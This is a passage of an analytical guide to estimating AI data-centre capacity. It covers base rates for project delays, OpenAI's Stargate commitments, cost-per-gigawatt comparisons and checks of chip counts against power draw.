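Separate projects can also depend on the same lender, grid or chip supplier. Suppose a country has five planned sites, each with a 50% chance of opening. In the first case below, the sites are independent. In the second, they all need the same lender, which has a 62.5% chance of going ahead. If it does, each site has an 80% chance of opening, and otherwise none opens.

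| | Independent sites | Same lender |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of sites | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that none opens | 3% | 38% |
| Chance that all five open | 3% | 20% |

Sharing a lender doesn't change the expected number of sites that open but makes it much more likely that all of them open or none do. An analyst who treated the sites as independent would estimate a 97% chance that at least one opens, when the actual chance is 62%.

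Stargate's sites share several risks of this kind. According to Epoch AI, Oracle owns or will own the chips at five of the seven US sites, which account for 8.1 GW of the roughly 9.5 GW of planned facility power. Trouble with Oracle's borrowing would affect all five. At least three of the seven rely on their own gas plants, so they compete for similar equipment. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that waits for the most efficient type of gas turbine have grown to as long as seven years, and that the rush for smaller turbines has lengthened those waits too.

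Politics can also affect many sites at once. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates who wanted to restrict new data centres won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, three states where OpenAI has large projects. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, also reports that OpenAI's executives then discussed revising the capacity they expect in 2027, though they had announced no cuts or delays.

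### How often announced data centres open on time

The most useful base rate comes from Currence, an energy-data firm that tracks 777 announced data centres of more than 50 MW. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports Currence's findings that more than a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 missed its completion date and that developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. Together, these figures suggest that at most about 65% arrived on schedule, but the estimate is rough because the first is a share of capacity and the second is a share of projects.

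Developers had scheduled about 16 GW for 2026, and Currence expected 30–50% of it to be late. But by Currence's own count of construction sites, only about 5 GW was under construction in July, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. A data centre typically takes 12–18 months to build, so hardly any of those 11 GW could open by December. Unless Currence missed a lot of construction, closer to 70% of the capacity will be late.

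These are rates of delay, and a late project may still open. Cancellations are harder to turn into a rate. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), Relae counted 16 US projects that local opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. The 16 projects had $64 billion of planned investment. Local governments formally rejected seven of them and blocked four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

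Relae's count of cancellations doesn't include the total number of projects they came from. If that total were the 777 projects on Currence's list, 16 cancellations a quarter would be about 8% a year, and a project that takes three years to complete would have a 22% chance of cancellation. The 22% is only a rough indication, because Relae's count covers only the United States and leaves out projects that failed for lack of money or customers, while Currence's list leaves out small sites. Totals that mix delays with cancellations are even less useful, such as the $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.

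Analysts sometimes borrow completion rates from elsewhere, such as the share of grid connection requests that lead to a working power plant, or the share of pledged foreign investment that companies actually make. Neither rate applies easily to data centres. A developer can file requests in several places for one project, so most requests can fail without any loss of capacity. Foreign investment pledges cover projects as different as car factories and shops.

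A site's own grid connection date is more informative than an average completion rate. Cleanview reports that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia has grown from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests for a time. A site that expects grid power in 2031 and has no other supply won't open in 2028.

For a phase with signed financing and visible construction, 0.65 is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that it opens on time. If a phase is due within a year and has no construction, that probability should be near zero, with a separate, higher estimate for opening later.

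### Stargate from January 2025 to December 2026

#### The first pledges

OpenAI announced Stargate on 21 January 2025 as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years and begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. The partners were still finalising "definitive agreements", so the project was more than a public statement but not yet a contract. Not all of the $100 billion was new, because it was said to include projects already under way, such as Abilene (S&P Global, 2025).

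Press reports collected by veda.ng put the shareholders' pledges at $19 billion each from SoftBank and OpenAI and $7 billion each from Oracle and MGX. These total $52 billion, about half of the first $100 billion and a tenth of the headline figure. Other investors and lenders were expected to supply the rest. SoftBank also reportedly planned to borrow most of its contribution.

The most firmly committed money at that stage was much smaller. In January 2025, JPMorgan lent a joint venture $2.3 billion for construction at Abilene, a site the venture leased to Oracle. In August, Bloomberg reported that Stargate had raised nothing towards the $500 billion, and SoftBank conceded that it needed more time.

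#### From money invested to capacity under contract

Meanwhile, in July 2025, Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop another 4.5 GW, though Campus Technology's *OpenAI, Oracle Expand AI Infrastructure Partnership* (2025) noted that they gave no locations or funding details. By September the agreement was for "up to" 4.5 GW. OpenAI (2025) valued it at more than $300 billion over five years and named five new sites, which brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 GW. OpenAI also expected to secure the full 10 GW and $500 billion by the end of 2025.

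OpenAI missed that date, having secured only about 7.5 GW, according to DIGITIMES. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed 10 GW, including more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. OpenAI called itself ahead of schedule relative to its original 2029 deadline, but it was about four months behind the target it had set in September.

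The promise had changed from dollars to gigawatts. The written announcement of January 2025 gave a sum of money but no figure in gigawatts. By April 2026 OpenAI was counting gigawatts under contract, regardless of who paid for them, and added that financing models "may evolve". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) said Stargate had become a "catchall brand" for all of the company's data-centre plans. Signing contracts for 10 GW is a real achievement, but it doesn't mean that anyone has invested $500 billion.

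OpenAI's wider spending plans also changed, and reports disagree on whether they grew or shrank. DIGITIMES reports that the company raised its projected compute spending through 2030 from $450 billion to $665 billion. *OpenAI Tempers Compute Spending Target To $600 Billion* (Mathew, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion, well below the $1.4 trillion that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned earlier. The new figures are similar, but the reports compare them with different earlier ones, so an analyst could describe the change as a rise of nearly half or a cut of more than half.

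#### What happened at the sites

In September 2025 OpenAI mentioned a "potential expansion" at Abilene. By April 2026 it had dropped the plan, and Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site. This reduced OpenAI's planned capacity in Abilene, but perhaps not the world's total. Cleanview found that two other Abilene buildings, due in March 2026 according to their permits, were still not online in June.

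OpenAI had also described two SoftBank sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, as able to "scale to 1.5 gigawatts over the next 18 months", or by March 2027. In April 2026, Epoch AI could see no large-scale data-centre construction at Lordstown and expected Milam to take until the end of 2028. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) still listed no working capacity at the site.

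#### An 8 GW lease in Ohio

In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT power at PORTS-Pike, a planned campus on and around a former uranium-enrichment site in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own it. The lease is a good example of a staged commitment:

- The first 800 MW should become available in 2028, and construction continues until 2032. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* reports that later phases depend on new power plants and transmission lines, permits and environmental reviews.
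- Nvidia supports the borrowing for land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW. It has an option on the other 3.75 GW, according to SB Energy (2026).
- OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, out of revenue, cash flow and money it raises, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*.

Nvidia's proposed guarantee shrank during negotiations from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, and its coverage narrowed to the first half of the project, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia Backs OpenAI's Ohio AI Campus With Up To $105 Billion Guarantee* reports that Nvidia's filing with the US financial regulator caps its payments at $105 billion.

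The chain method can turn these terms into an estimate. The probabilities below are judgements. The first is the starting value from the base rates, which is generous for a site this early in construction. The second accounts for the power plants and lines that have yet to be built, and the third for the lack of any financing decision on the last part.

| Part of PORTS-Pike | IT power | Chance if the previous part opens | Overall chance | Expected capacity |
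|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2028 | 0.80 GW | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.52 GW |
| Rest of the part with Nvidia's support | 3.45 GW | 0.6 | 0.39 | 1.35 GW |
| The part under option | 3.75 GW | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.59 GW |
| **Total** | **8.00 GW** | | | **2.45 GW** |

The expected capacity is about 31% of the headline figure. That would still be roughly twice the IT power of Colossus 2 today, so a heavy discount doesn't always rule out a frontier-scale site.

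#### The position in December 2026

In October, OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round by $10 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). A week later, it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

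By its own account, Oracle is in a stronger position. On 20 November it said it had secured all the funding it needs for its OpenAI contract. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) links this to a $20 billion sale of debt and shares earlier that month. Part of the package is vendor financing, meaning credit from suppliers. If Oracle is right, its sites have passed the funding step, which is a big change from August 2025. They still need power and chips on time, and the statement doesn't cover SoftBank's sites or PORTS-Pike.

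| Measure of Stargate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced in January 2025 | $500 billion |
| Reported shareholder pledges, January 2025 | $52 billion |
| Planned at the seven US sites, April 2026 | Over 9 GW of facility power |
| Under contract, April 2026 | Over 10 GW |
| Working at Abilene, November 2026 | 0.82 GW of IT power |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the capital cost of the working part of Abilene at $31 billion. Almost halfway through the four years, that is 6% of the $500 billion and less than a third of the $100 billion that the partners were to begin deploying immediately. Actual spending is higher, because the $31 billion leaves out unfinished sites and the cloud company CoreWeave's projects, which OpenAI also counts as part of Stargate. Much of the rest may still be spent by 2029, but a forecast of $100 billion of working data centres by now would have been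 far too high.

### Companies that spend more than they announce

Discounts of this size would have misled anyone forecasting the spending of the largest technology companies. In early 2025, Alphabet planned about $75 billion of capital spending for the year and spent about $91 billion. Meta planned $60–65 billion and spent about $72 billion, while Amazon planned about $100 billion and spent about $131 billion. All three exceeded their plans by at least a tenth, and Amazon by nearly a third. Their first plans for 2026 were higher still, at $175–185 billion for Alphabet, $115–135 billion for Meta and about $200 billion for Amazon. Full results for 2026 will arrive in early 2027.

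Currence's base rates come only from data centre projects, so they avoid the objection that applies to figures on power plants or foreign investment, which come from other industries. But they combine companies that can pay from their own profits with developers who still need a lender and a tenant. The rates are probably too pessimistic for the first group and too optimistic for the second.

The overspending by Alphabet, Meta and Amazon was also measured against their announced totals for the next 12 months, and they had presumably already ordered much of what those totals covered. Most headline figures cover several years and name particular sites. A company can exceed its total and still abandon a site, as Microsoft did when it withdrew from Loughton. For a large company's own one-year total, firmness should be 1 or slightly higher. A named site from the same company still needs a discount,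 though a smaller one than for a site whose builder has to raise the money first.

OpenAI's announcements, unlike Alphabet's or Meta's, need the full chain of probabilities, even though OpenAI has often raised its targets. It depends on investors for part of the money and on Oracle, SoftBank and others to build.

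## Converting money into gigawatts

Dividing the compute money by the cost per gigawatt gives the capacity in IT power or facility power, depending on which one the cost refers to. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $10 billion buys 0.26 GW for the computers. At its figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the same site comes to 0.33 GW, which includes cooling and losses.

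Epoch AI uses the $38 billion figure for every site, regardless of its chips or opening date. It reasons that hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost and that the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. It acknowledges that real costs vary a good deal with negotiated prices, local wages and tax relief.

In November 2025, Epoch AI gave a higher figure of $44 billion, made up of $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The 14% drop to $38 billion probably comes from a change in definition rather than lower prices. The older figure was for a gigawatt of "server power", meaning the AI servers alone, while the newer one is for a gigawatt of total IT power. Epoch AI assumes that total IT power is 1.14 times server power, so $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is about $43 billion per gigawatt of server power. Its figure per gigawatt of facility power was about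 $30 billion both times.

### Other estimates and the power they count

The research firm Bernstein estimated in autumn 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $35 billion with Nvidia's GB200 chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) contrasts this with the $50–60 billion Nvidia had given investors. The Information also cites an estimate of up to $50 billion from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating later chips that would cost more per gigawatt. Two other chip companies, Broadcom and AMD, gave figures of $15–20 billion per gigawatt, but these covered only a chip supplier's potential sales, which are part of the cost of a site.

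Several newer estimates appeared in 2026:

- Bernstein's October figures run from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chip, according to 财联社's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese news report. The top figure is for Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows the GB200 and GB300.
- Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates $41 billion, using GB300 racks.
- Bloomberg Intelligence estimates $30.7 billion for a gigawatt at Abilene, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026).
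- Bank of America's range is $49–57 million per megawatt, or $49–57 billion per gigawatt, according to ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026).

These figures count different kinds of power, so they need converting before comparison. Bernstein assumes the racks of AI servers draw 78% of a site's total load, with a PUE of 1.15. Its cost is therefore per gigawatt of facility power, and multiplying it by 1.15 gives the cost per gigawatt of IT power. Van Nieuwerburgh also counts facility power, with a PUE of 1.2.

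| Estimate | Chips | As published, $ billion per GW | Power counted | $ billion per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, current | Any | 38 | IT | 38 |
| Bernstein, autumn 2025 | GB200 | 35 | Facility | 40 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | GB200 | 36.5 | Facility | 42 |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | Rubin | 39.5 | Facility | 45 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | GB300 | 41 | Facility | 49 |
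| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Not stated | 30.7 | Not stated | 31–43 |
| Bank of America, October 2026 | Not stated | 49–57 | Not stated | At least 49–57 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Not stated | 50–60 | Not stated | At least 50–60 |

Epoch AI's published figure is higher than Bernstein's for the GB200, but on a common basis it is lower, and it is the lowest of all the estimates that specify which power is counted. An analyst who uses $38 billion will therefore tend to slightly overestimate capacity.

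Bloomberg Intelligence's figure is given as a range because its gigawatt could refer to either IT power or facility power, which is 1.4 times IT power at Abilene. Facility power is more likely, because chips and servers would then cost $24 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to Epoch AI's $26 billion for servers and networks. If Bloomberg Intelligence meant IT power, they would cost only $17 billion.

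Most of the gap between Epoch AI's and Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimates comes from hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh's example is a campus with 200 MW of facility power and about 167 MW of IT power. It costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for IT equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. The IT equipment costs $34 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $8 billion more than Epoch AI estimates.

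Slides from Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh teaches, give the same $5.6 billion by multiplying 70% of the site's power by $40 million per megawatt. That $40 million excludes the building and applies to only part of the load, so anyone who used it as the cost per megawatt of a complete site would get a plausible answer, but only by accident.

### Chip generations and memory prices

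Bernstein's cost estimate for Rubin changed a lot within four months. In June 2026 it was $47.3 billion per gigawatt of facility power, compared with $40.5 billion for the previous generation (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). Bernstein expected each Rubin rack to cost $9.1 million, largely because of the rising price of memory. A gigawatt would power 3,557 racks, costing $32.3 billion, and the buildings and equipment around them would cost another $15 billion.

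By October, Bernstein had cut its estimates to $7.52 million per rack and $39.5 billion per gigawatt. One reason was that it had lowered its assumed price for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each AI chip, from $48 to $30.60 a gigabyte. Across the 3,557 racks in a gigawatt, the cheaper memory saves about $1.4 billion, less than a fifth of the total reduction of $7.8 billion.

A larger part of the reduction, about $3.8 billion, came from storage. Bernstein now expects a rack to contain 576 terabytes of storage instead of about 2,200, and no longer includes storage outside the rack in the rack's price. Owners who need the extra storage will still have to buy it, which could add several billion dollars per gigawatt to the October figure. Lower estimates for buildings, power and cooling account for another $2.3 billion of the reduction. The October figure is more up to date,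 but Bernstein warns that volatile memory prices may soon make its model obsolete.

Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Using that price in Bernstein's October model gives $40.4 billion per gigawatt, which supports the lower figure.

The $47 billion figure also has less support than it seems to. 董 reports in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元* that the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn quoted it in June. But the data the chairman cited had the same 3,557 racks at the same $9.1 million each as Bernstein's estimate, so the figure almost certainly came from Bernstein.

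The cost per gigawatt rises much less than the price of a rack. Bernstein's October price for a Rubin rack is 82% above its $4.13 million price for a GB200 rack, but the cost per gigawatt is only 8% higher. A Rubin rack draws more power, about 220 kilowatts, so fewer fit into each gigawatt. This supports Epoch AI's decision to use one cost for all chips, although a slow rise is likely. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the cost of a given capacity to grow by about 4% a year, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*.

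Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a higher cost per gigawatt can still mean cheaper computing. The cost per gigawatt and the number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt should therefore come from the same chip generation. Combining the older chips' cost with the newer chips' computing per gigawatt will overestimate how much computing the money buys.

### Supplier margins and custom chips

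Part of the cost of each gigawatt is the chip maker's profit. In Bernstein's 2025 estimate, Nvidia's gross profit alone was about 29% of the total, or $10 billion per gigawatt. A company that designs its own chips can avoid some of this cost, but it still pays a partner such as Broadcom to help produce them. Bernstein calculated at the time that custom chips would cut the total cost by about 19%.

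Bernstein's October figures suggest a smaller saving. One system of Google's TPU v7 chips costs $2.69 million, just over a third of the price of a Rubin rack. But the system draws only about 80 kilowatts, so a gigawatt needs 9,783 of them, and the complete site costs $39.0 billion, almost the same as with Rubin. A site using OpenAI's custom chip, Jalapeno, costs $34.6 billion, 12% less than with Rubin. Bernstein treats these two estimates as especially uncertain because Google and OpenAI publish less about their hardware than Nvidia does.

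The Nvidia price is the right one for most national projects, because a government or a small cloud company has no chip of its own. An analyst should use a lower cost only if the sponsor has named a custom chip and already has a supply of it.

### Location and power supply

Location mostly affects the cost of construction. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction at $8–12 million per megawatt in the United States and $5.5–6.5 million in China. At the midpoints of these ranges, building in China saves about $4 billion per gigawatt.

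The hardware can change the total far more. ChinaTalk compares two 400 MW sites, an American one with GB200 racks and a Chinese one with Huawei's best systems. Construction and hardware cost $9.6 billion at the American site and $6.6 billion at the Chinese one, or $24 billion and $16 billion per gigawatt. The Chinese site costs a third less but does only about half as much computing in ChinaTalk's training example. Both totals are low compared with the estimates above, partly because ChinaTalk leaves out most of the network between racks and assumes a GB200 rack costs only $2.6 million.

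A sensible estimate for a European site keeps Epoch AI's $26 billion for servers and networks and adjusts only the $12 billion for construction. Even a large difference in building costs has a limited effect. If they are 25% higher than in the United States, the total rises from $38 billion to $41 billion per gigawatt, and the same money buys 7% less capacity.

A sponsor that builds a power plant has a further cost to cover. Epoch AI's figure doesn't include a plant, and neither does the $2 billion per gigawatt of facility power that Van Nieuwerburgh adds for substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection. The plant has to supply the cooling as well as the computers, so a gigawatt of IT power requires at least 1.2–1.4 GW of generation. Each extra $1 billion spent on generation per gigawatt of IT power reduces the capacity that a fixed total can buy by about 2.6%.

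### Totals that include years of operation or rent

Dividing a total that includes years of operation by $38 billion overestimates capacity. Epoch AI's model helps correct this because its annual cost, $8.5 million per megawatt of IT power, separates into three parts.

The model turns each capital cost into equal yearly payments by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor. The factor depends on how long the asset lasts, n years, and the yearly return that investors expect, r:

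```
capital recovery factor  =  r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

annual cost per GW  =  servers and networks  +  construction  +  running costs
                    =  26 × 0.24             +  12 × 0.13     +  about 0.7
                    =  $8.5 billion
```

Most of the $0.7 billion for running costs is electricity. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and average use of 71% of capacity, which gives about $0.6 billion a year. Bernstein assumes 15 cents and full power all year, which gives $1.3 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Raising only the electricity price in Epoch AI's model to 15 cents would increase the total annual cost by about 6%.

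The life of the servers matters much more. At an expected return of 9%, a life of five and a half years gives the factor of 0.24. A life of three years raises the factor to 0.40 and the annual cost to about $13 billion per gigawatt, while a life of seven years lowers them to 0.20 and $7 billion.

In their accounts, companies mostly assume that servers last four to six years. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave write off their servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five, while Microsoft uses two to six years for its computing equipment. ChinaTalk assumes three years but adds that chips can last much longer, and that three years may only be the point at which replacing them saves money. Three years is therefore a pessimistic assumption for a site that will run chatbots on older chips, but it may be realistic for one that has to stay near the frontier.

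For a total that covers construction and operation:

```
capacity (GW)  =  total in $ billion
                  / (38 + 26 × number of server replacements + 0.7 × years of operation)
```

Suppose a government announces $20 billion to build an AI data centre and run it for ten years. If the original servers last the whole time, the cost is $45 billion per GW, so the money buys 20 / 45 = 0.44 GW. If all the servers are replaced once, the cost is $71 billion per GW, so it buys 20 / 71 = 0.28 GW. Dividing the $20 billion by $38 billion per GW gives 0.53 GW, almost twice the capacity available at any one time with a replacement.

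Leases are harder to convert because customers pay a market price that can be well above the owner's cost. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel as putting rent at $10–15 million a year per megawatt of facility power, chips included. Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 million per megawatt of IT power is about $6.7 million per megawatt of facility power, so the market rent is 1.5 to 2.2 times the cost.

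OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, worth more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 GW, can be used to test these methods. It costs about $13 million per megawatt a year, which is within Patel's range. Dividing the $300 billion by $38 billion gives 7.9 GW, and dividing it by five years of Epoch AI's annual cost gives 7.1 GW, both far too high. Using $12 million per megawatt a year gives 5.0 GW, only slightly above the contract's 4.5 GW. The cost-based formula for leases therefore gives an upper limit, and the market rent gives a better estimate when the provider leases out capacity at a profit.

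### Two French gigawatts

Two projects on the French list, the MGX campus and Fluidstack's supercomputer, each have an announced capacity of about one gigawatt, but their prices are very different. On 10 February 2025, the day of the announcement, a euro was worth about $1.03.

| | MGX, lower price | MGX, upper price | Fluidstack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced money | €30 billion | €50 billion | €10 billion |
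| In dollars | $30.9 billion | $51.5 billion | $10.3 billion |
| IT power at $38 billion per GW | 0.81 GW | 1.36 GW | 0.27 GW |
| Facility power at $30 billion per GW | 1.03 GW | 1.72 GW | 0.34 GW |

MGX's price range is reasonable for a complete site. The low end matches Epoch AI's rate for one gigawatt of facility power. The high end would cover a gigawatt of IT power even at Van Nieuwerburgh's higher figure of $49 billion.

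We can also tell from the number of chips that Fluidstack's initial €10 billion cannot pay for a complete gigawatt. According to *France and the EU announced big AI investments*, Fluidstack promised 500,000 "next-generation AI chips", which leaves about $21,000 per chip for everything, including the building. Bernstein estimated in October that a GB200 rack with 72 chips costs $4.13 million, or about $57,000 per chip. At that price, 500,000 chips would cost almost $29 billion without the building.

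The initial sum could have paid for one of three things:

- A complete first stage of 0.27 GW.
- Servers and networks for 0.40 GW, in a building that someone else finances.
- Buildings with room for 0.86 GW of computers, which is roughly one gigawatt of facility power, with no chips.

*France and the EU announced big AI investments* suggests that MGX's estimate was high and Fluidstack's was low, and notes that Fluidstack was vague about what the first €10 billion would cover. That vagueness probably explains most of the gap between Fluidstack's figure and the usual cost, because a low estimate might be 20% or 30% under the usual cost, but Fluidstack's is 73% under it. An analyst should therefore record 0.27 GW for the announced money and treat the remaining 0.73 GW as a later phase that needs about another €27 billion.

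Together, the two projects promised about 2 GW, but the announced sums would have paid for only about 1.1–1.3 GW of IT power, assuming MGX built no more than the gigawatt it promised. The exchange rate makes little difference to this result. On 30 July 2026, the Associated Press converted €10 billion to $11.4 billion, and at that rate of $1.14 per euro, Fluidstack's money would buy 0.30 GW. The later rate is better for chips that a sponsor has yet to order, because Nvidia's prices are in dollars.

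### Money that pays only for buildings

Press articles often give a cost per megawatt without saying whether it includes chips. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) gives $10–20 million per megawatt for "AI-optimized" data centres. This is a plausible price for the building with its power and cooling, but it is far below the cost of a complete AI site, including chips.

Treating that range as the full cost implies that $10 billion buys 0.5–1.0 GW of computing. If the $10 billion has to cover chips too, it buys 0.26 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt, so the first estimate is 1.9 to 3.8 times too high.

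The opposite mistake is to divide money for buildings by the cost of a complete site, including chips. At Meta's Hyperion campus, according to 许, a separate company set up with outside investors holds about $30 billion of the project's assets and leases them to Meta. If the $30 billion included chips, it would pay for about 0.79 GW of IT power, or roughly 0.95 million H100-equivalents with chips like the GB200. Epoch AI expects 3.7 million at Hyperion by January 2028. To provide that many with 0.79 GW, the chips would have to do nearly four times as much computing per watt as the GB200. The $30 billion therefore probably pays mainly for buildings.

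At $12 billion per gigawatt, $30 billion would buy space for 2.5 GW. Someone would then have to spend about $65 billion on servers and networks to fill it. Assuming that the $30 billion included the chips would mean underestimating the capacity of the campus by more than two-thirds and missing most of the spending.

### How much capacity $10 billion buys

Most estimates with stated terms put the cost of a complete site at $38–50 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $10 billion buys 0.20–0.26 GW. Including Bloomberg Intelligence's lowest estimate and Bank of America's upper figure widens this range to 0.18–0.33 GW. The ranges below use Epoch AI's costs, with Van Nieuwerburgh's figure as the high estimate for servers, Loynds' range for buildings and Patel's range for market rents.

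| What the $10 billion pays for | IT power |
|---|---|
| A complete AI data centre | 0.20–0.26 GW |
| Servers and networks for an existing building | 0.30–0.38 GW |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling, without servers | Space for 0.5–1.0 GW |
| A five-year lease with chips, at the owner's cost | 0.15–0.29 GW |
| A five-year lease with chips, at market rent | 0.11–0.16 GW |

The upper end of the first range, 0.26 GW, suits a site with GB200 chips and an ordinary grid connection. For a site that will use Rubin chips, $45 billion per gigawatt is a better estimate, so $10 billion buys 0.22 GW. If the sum is in euros, every figure in the table is 14% higher at the July 2026 exchange rate.

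## Checking chip counts against power draw

Once an analyst knows how many gigawatts the money buys, the next step is to work out how many chips that power can run. The same arithmetic can test an announcement that states both chips and power. The formulas below come from Epoch AI. The first gives the IT power that a number of chips needs:

```
IT power (kW)  =  number of chips × server power per chip (kW) × 1.14
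```

Server power per chip is the power of a whole AI server, including its ordinary processors, memory and networking, divided by the number of AI chips inside. The factor of 1.14 covers the rest of the IT equipment on the site.

Data sheets often give only the rated power of the chip itself, which is the most heat its cooling has to remove. A larger factor then covers the rest of the server as well:

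```
IT power (kW)  ≈  number of chips × rated power per chip (kW) × 1.74
```

Cooling, lighting and conversion losses come on top:

```
facility power (kW)  =  IT power (kW) × peak PUE
```

The last formula converts chips into H100-equivalents:

```
capacity (H100e)  =  number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip
                     / (1.979 × 10^15 operations per second)
```

### A worked example with GB200 chips

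SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a rated power of 1,200 watts for each GPU in a GB200 rack. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 2.09 kW of IT power per GPU. For 100,000 of them:

```
IT power        =  100,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74                   =  209 MW
facility power  =  209 MW × 1.2 to 1.4                       =  251 to 292 MW
capacity        =  100,000 × 5.0 × 10^15 / (1.979 × 10^15)   =  253,000 H100e
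```

A cluster of 500,000 needs 1.04 GW of IT power, or 1.25–1.46 GW of facility power, and provides 1.26 million H100e.

Manufacturers' figures for the same hardware are close to 2.09 kW per GPU. The reference design in NVIDIA (2025) allows 1.2 MW for a block of eight racks with 576 GPUs, or 2.08 kW each. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a technical guide to these racks, gives about 120 kW per rack, or 1.9 kW of IT power per GPU after adding the 14%. The server maker Supermicro gives 125–135 kW per rack, or 2.0–2.1 kW per GPU on the same basis. SpaceX described the first cluster at Colossus 2 in its stock-market filing as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power, which would make the IT power 239 MW, or 2.2 kW per GPU. At 1.9–2.2 kW per GPU, 100,000 chips need 190–220 MW.

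The 1.74 multiplier is less reliable for other chips because Epoch AI derived it from the GB200 rack. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the multiplier gives 1.2 kW per chip. But Epoch AI estimates that the first stage of Colossus 1 used 35 MW for 25,000 H100s, or 1.4 kW per chip.

### Announcements that state both chips and power

Dividing the stated power by the stated number of chips gives a figure to compare with known hardware:

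| IT power per stated chip | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| About 0.8 kW | Amazon's Trainium2, or H100-equivalents reported as chips |
| About 1.4 kW | H100s |
| 1.5–1.8 kW | Huawei's recent chips or Google's TPU v7 |
| 1.9–2.2 kW | GB200s or similar |
| About 3.5 kW | Nvidia's Rubin |
| About 4.2 kW | GB200 "superchips", which hold two GPUs each |
| Over 5 kW | Room for later phases, or power for something else |

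The Rubin figure assumes 220 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs. If a sponsor quotes facility power, every figure in the table rises by 20–40%, so a GB200 site could come to between 1.9 and 3 kW per GPU.

Here is the test on five announcements:

| Project | Stated chips | Stated power | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evroc, France | 50,000 | 96 MW | 1.9 kW |
| Microsoft and Nscale, Loughton | 23,000 | 50 MW | 2.2 kW |
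| Fluidstack, France | 500,000 | 1 GW | 2.0 kW |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | 4–5 million | 10 GW | 2.0–2.5 kW |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | 160,000 | About 1 GW | About 6 kW |

The first three are consistent with GB200s, but this is weak evidence that anyone will build them, because a sponsor can calculate a chip count from the power before ordering anything. Fluidstack's initial €10 billion would pay for only about a quarter of the gigawatt it promised.

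The chip count and power draw can also agree because both describe the finished site. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, which matched its advertised 550,000 chips at 1.8 kW each. But Tom's Hardware reported that satellite pictures showed only 350 MW of cooling, enough for at most about 170,000 chips.

#### When the power is too high for the chips

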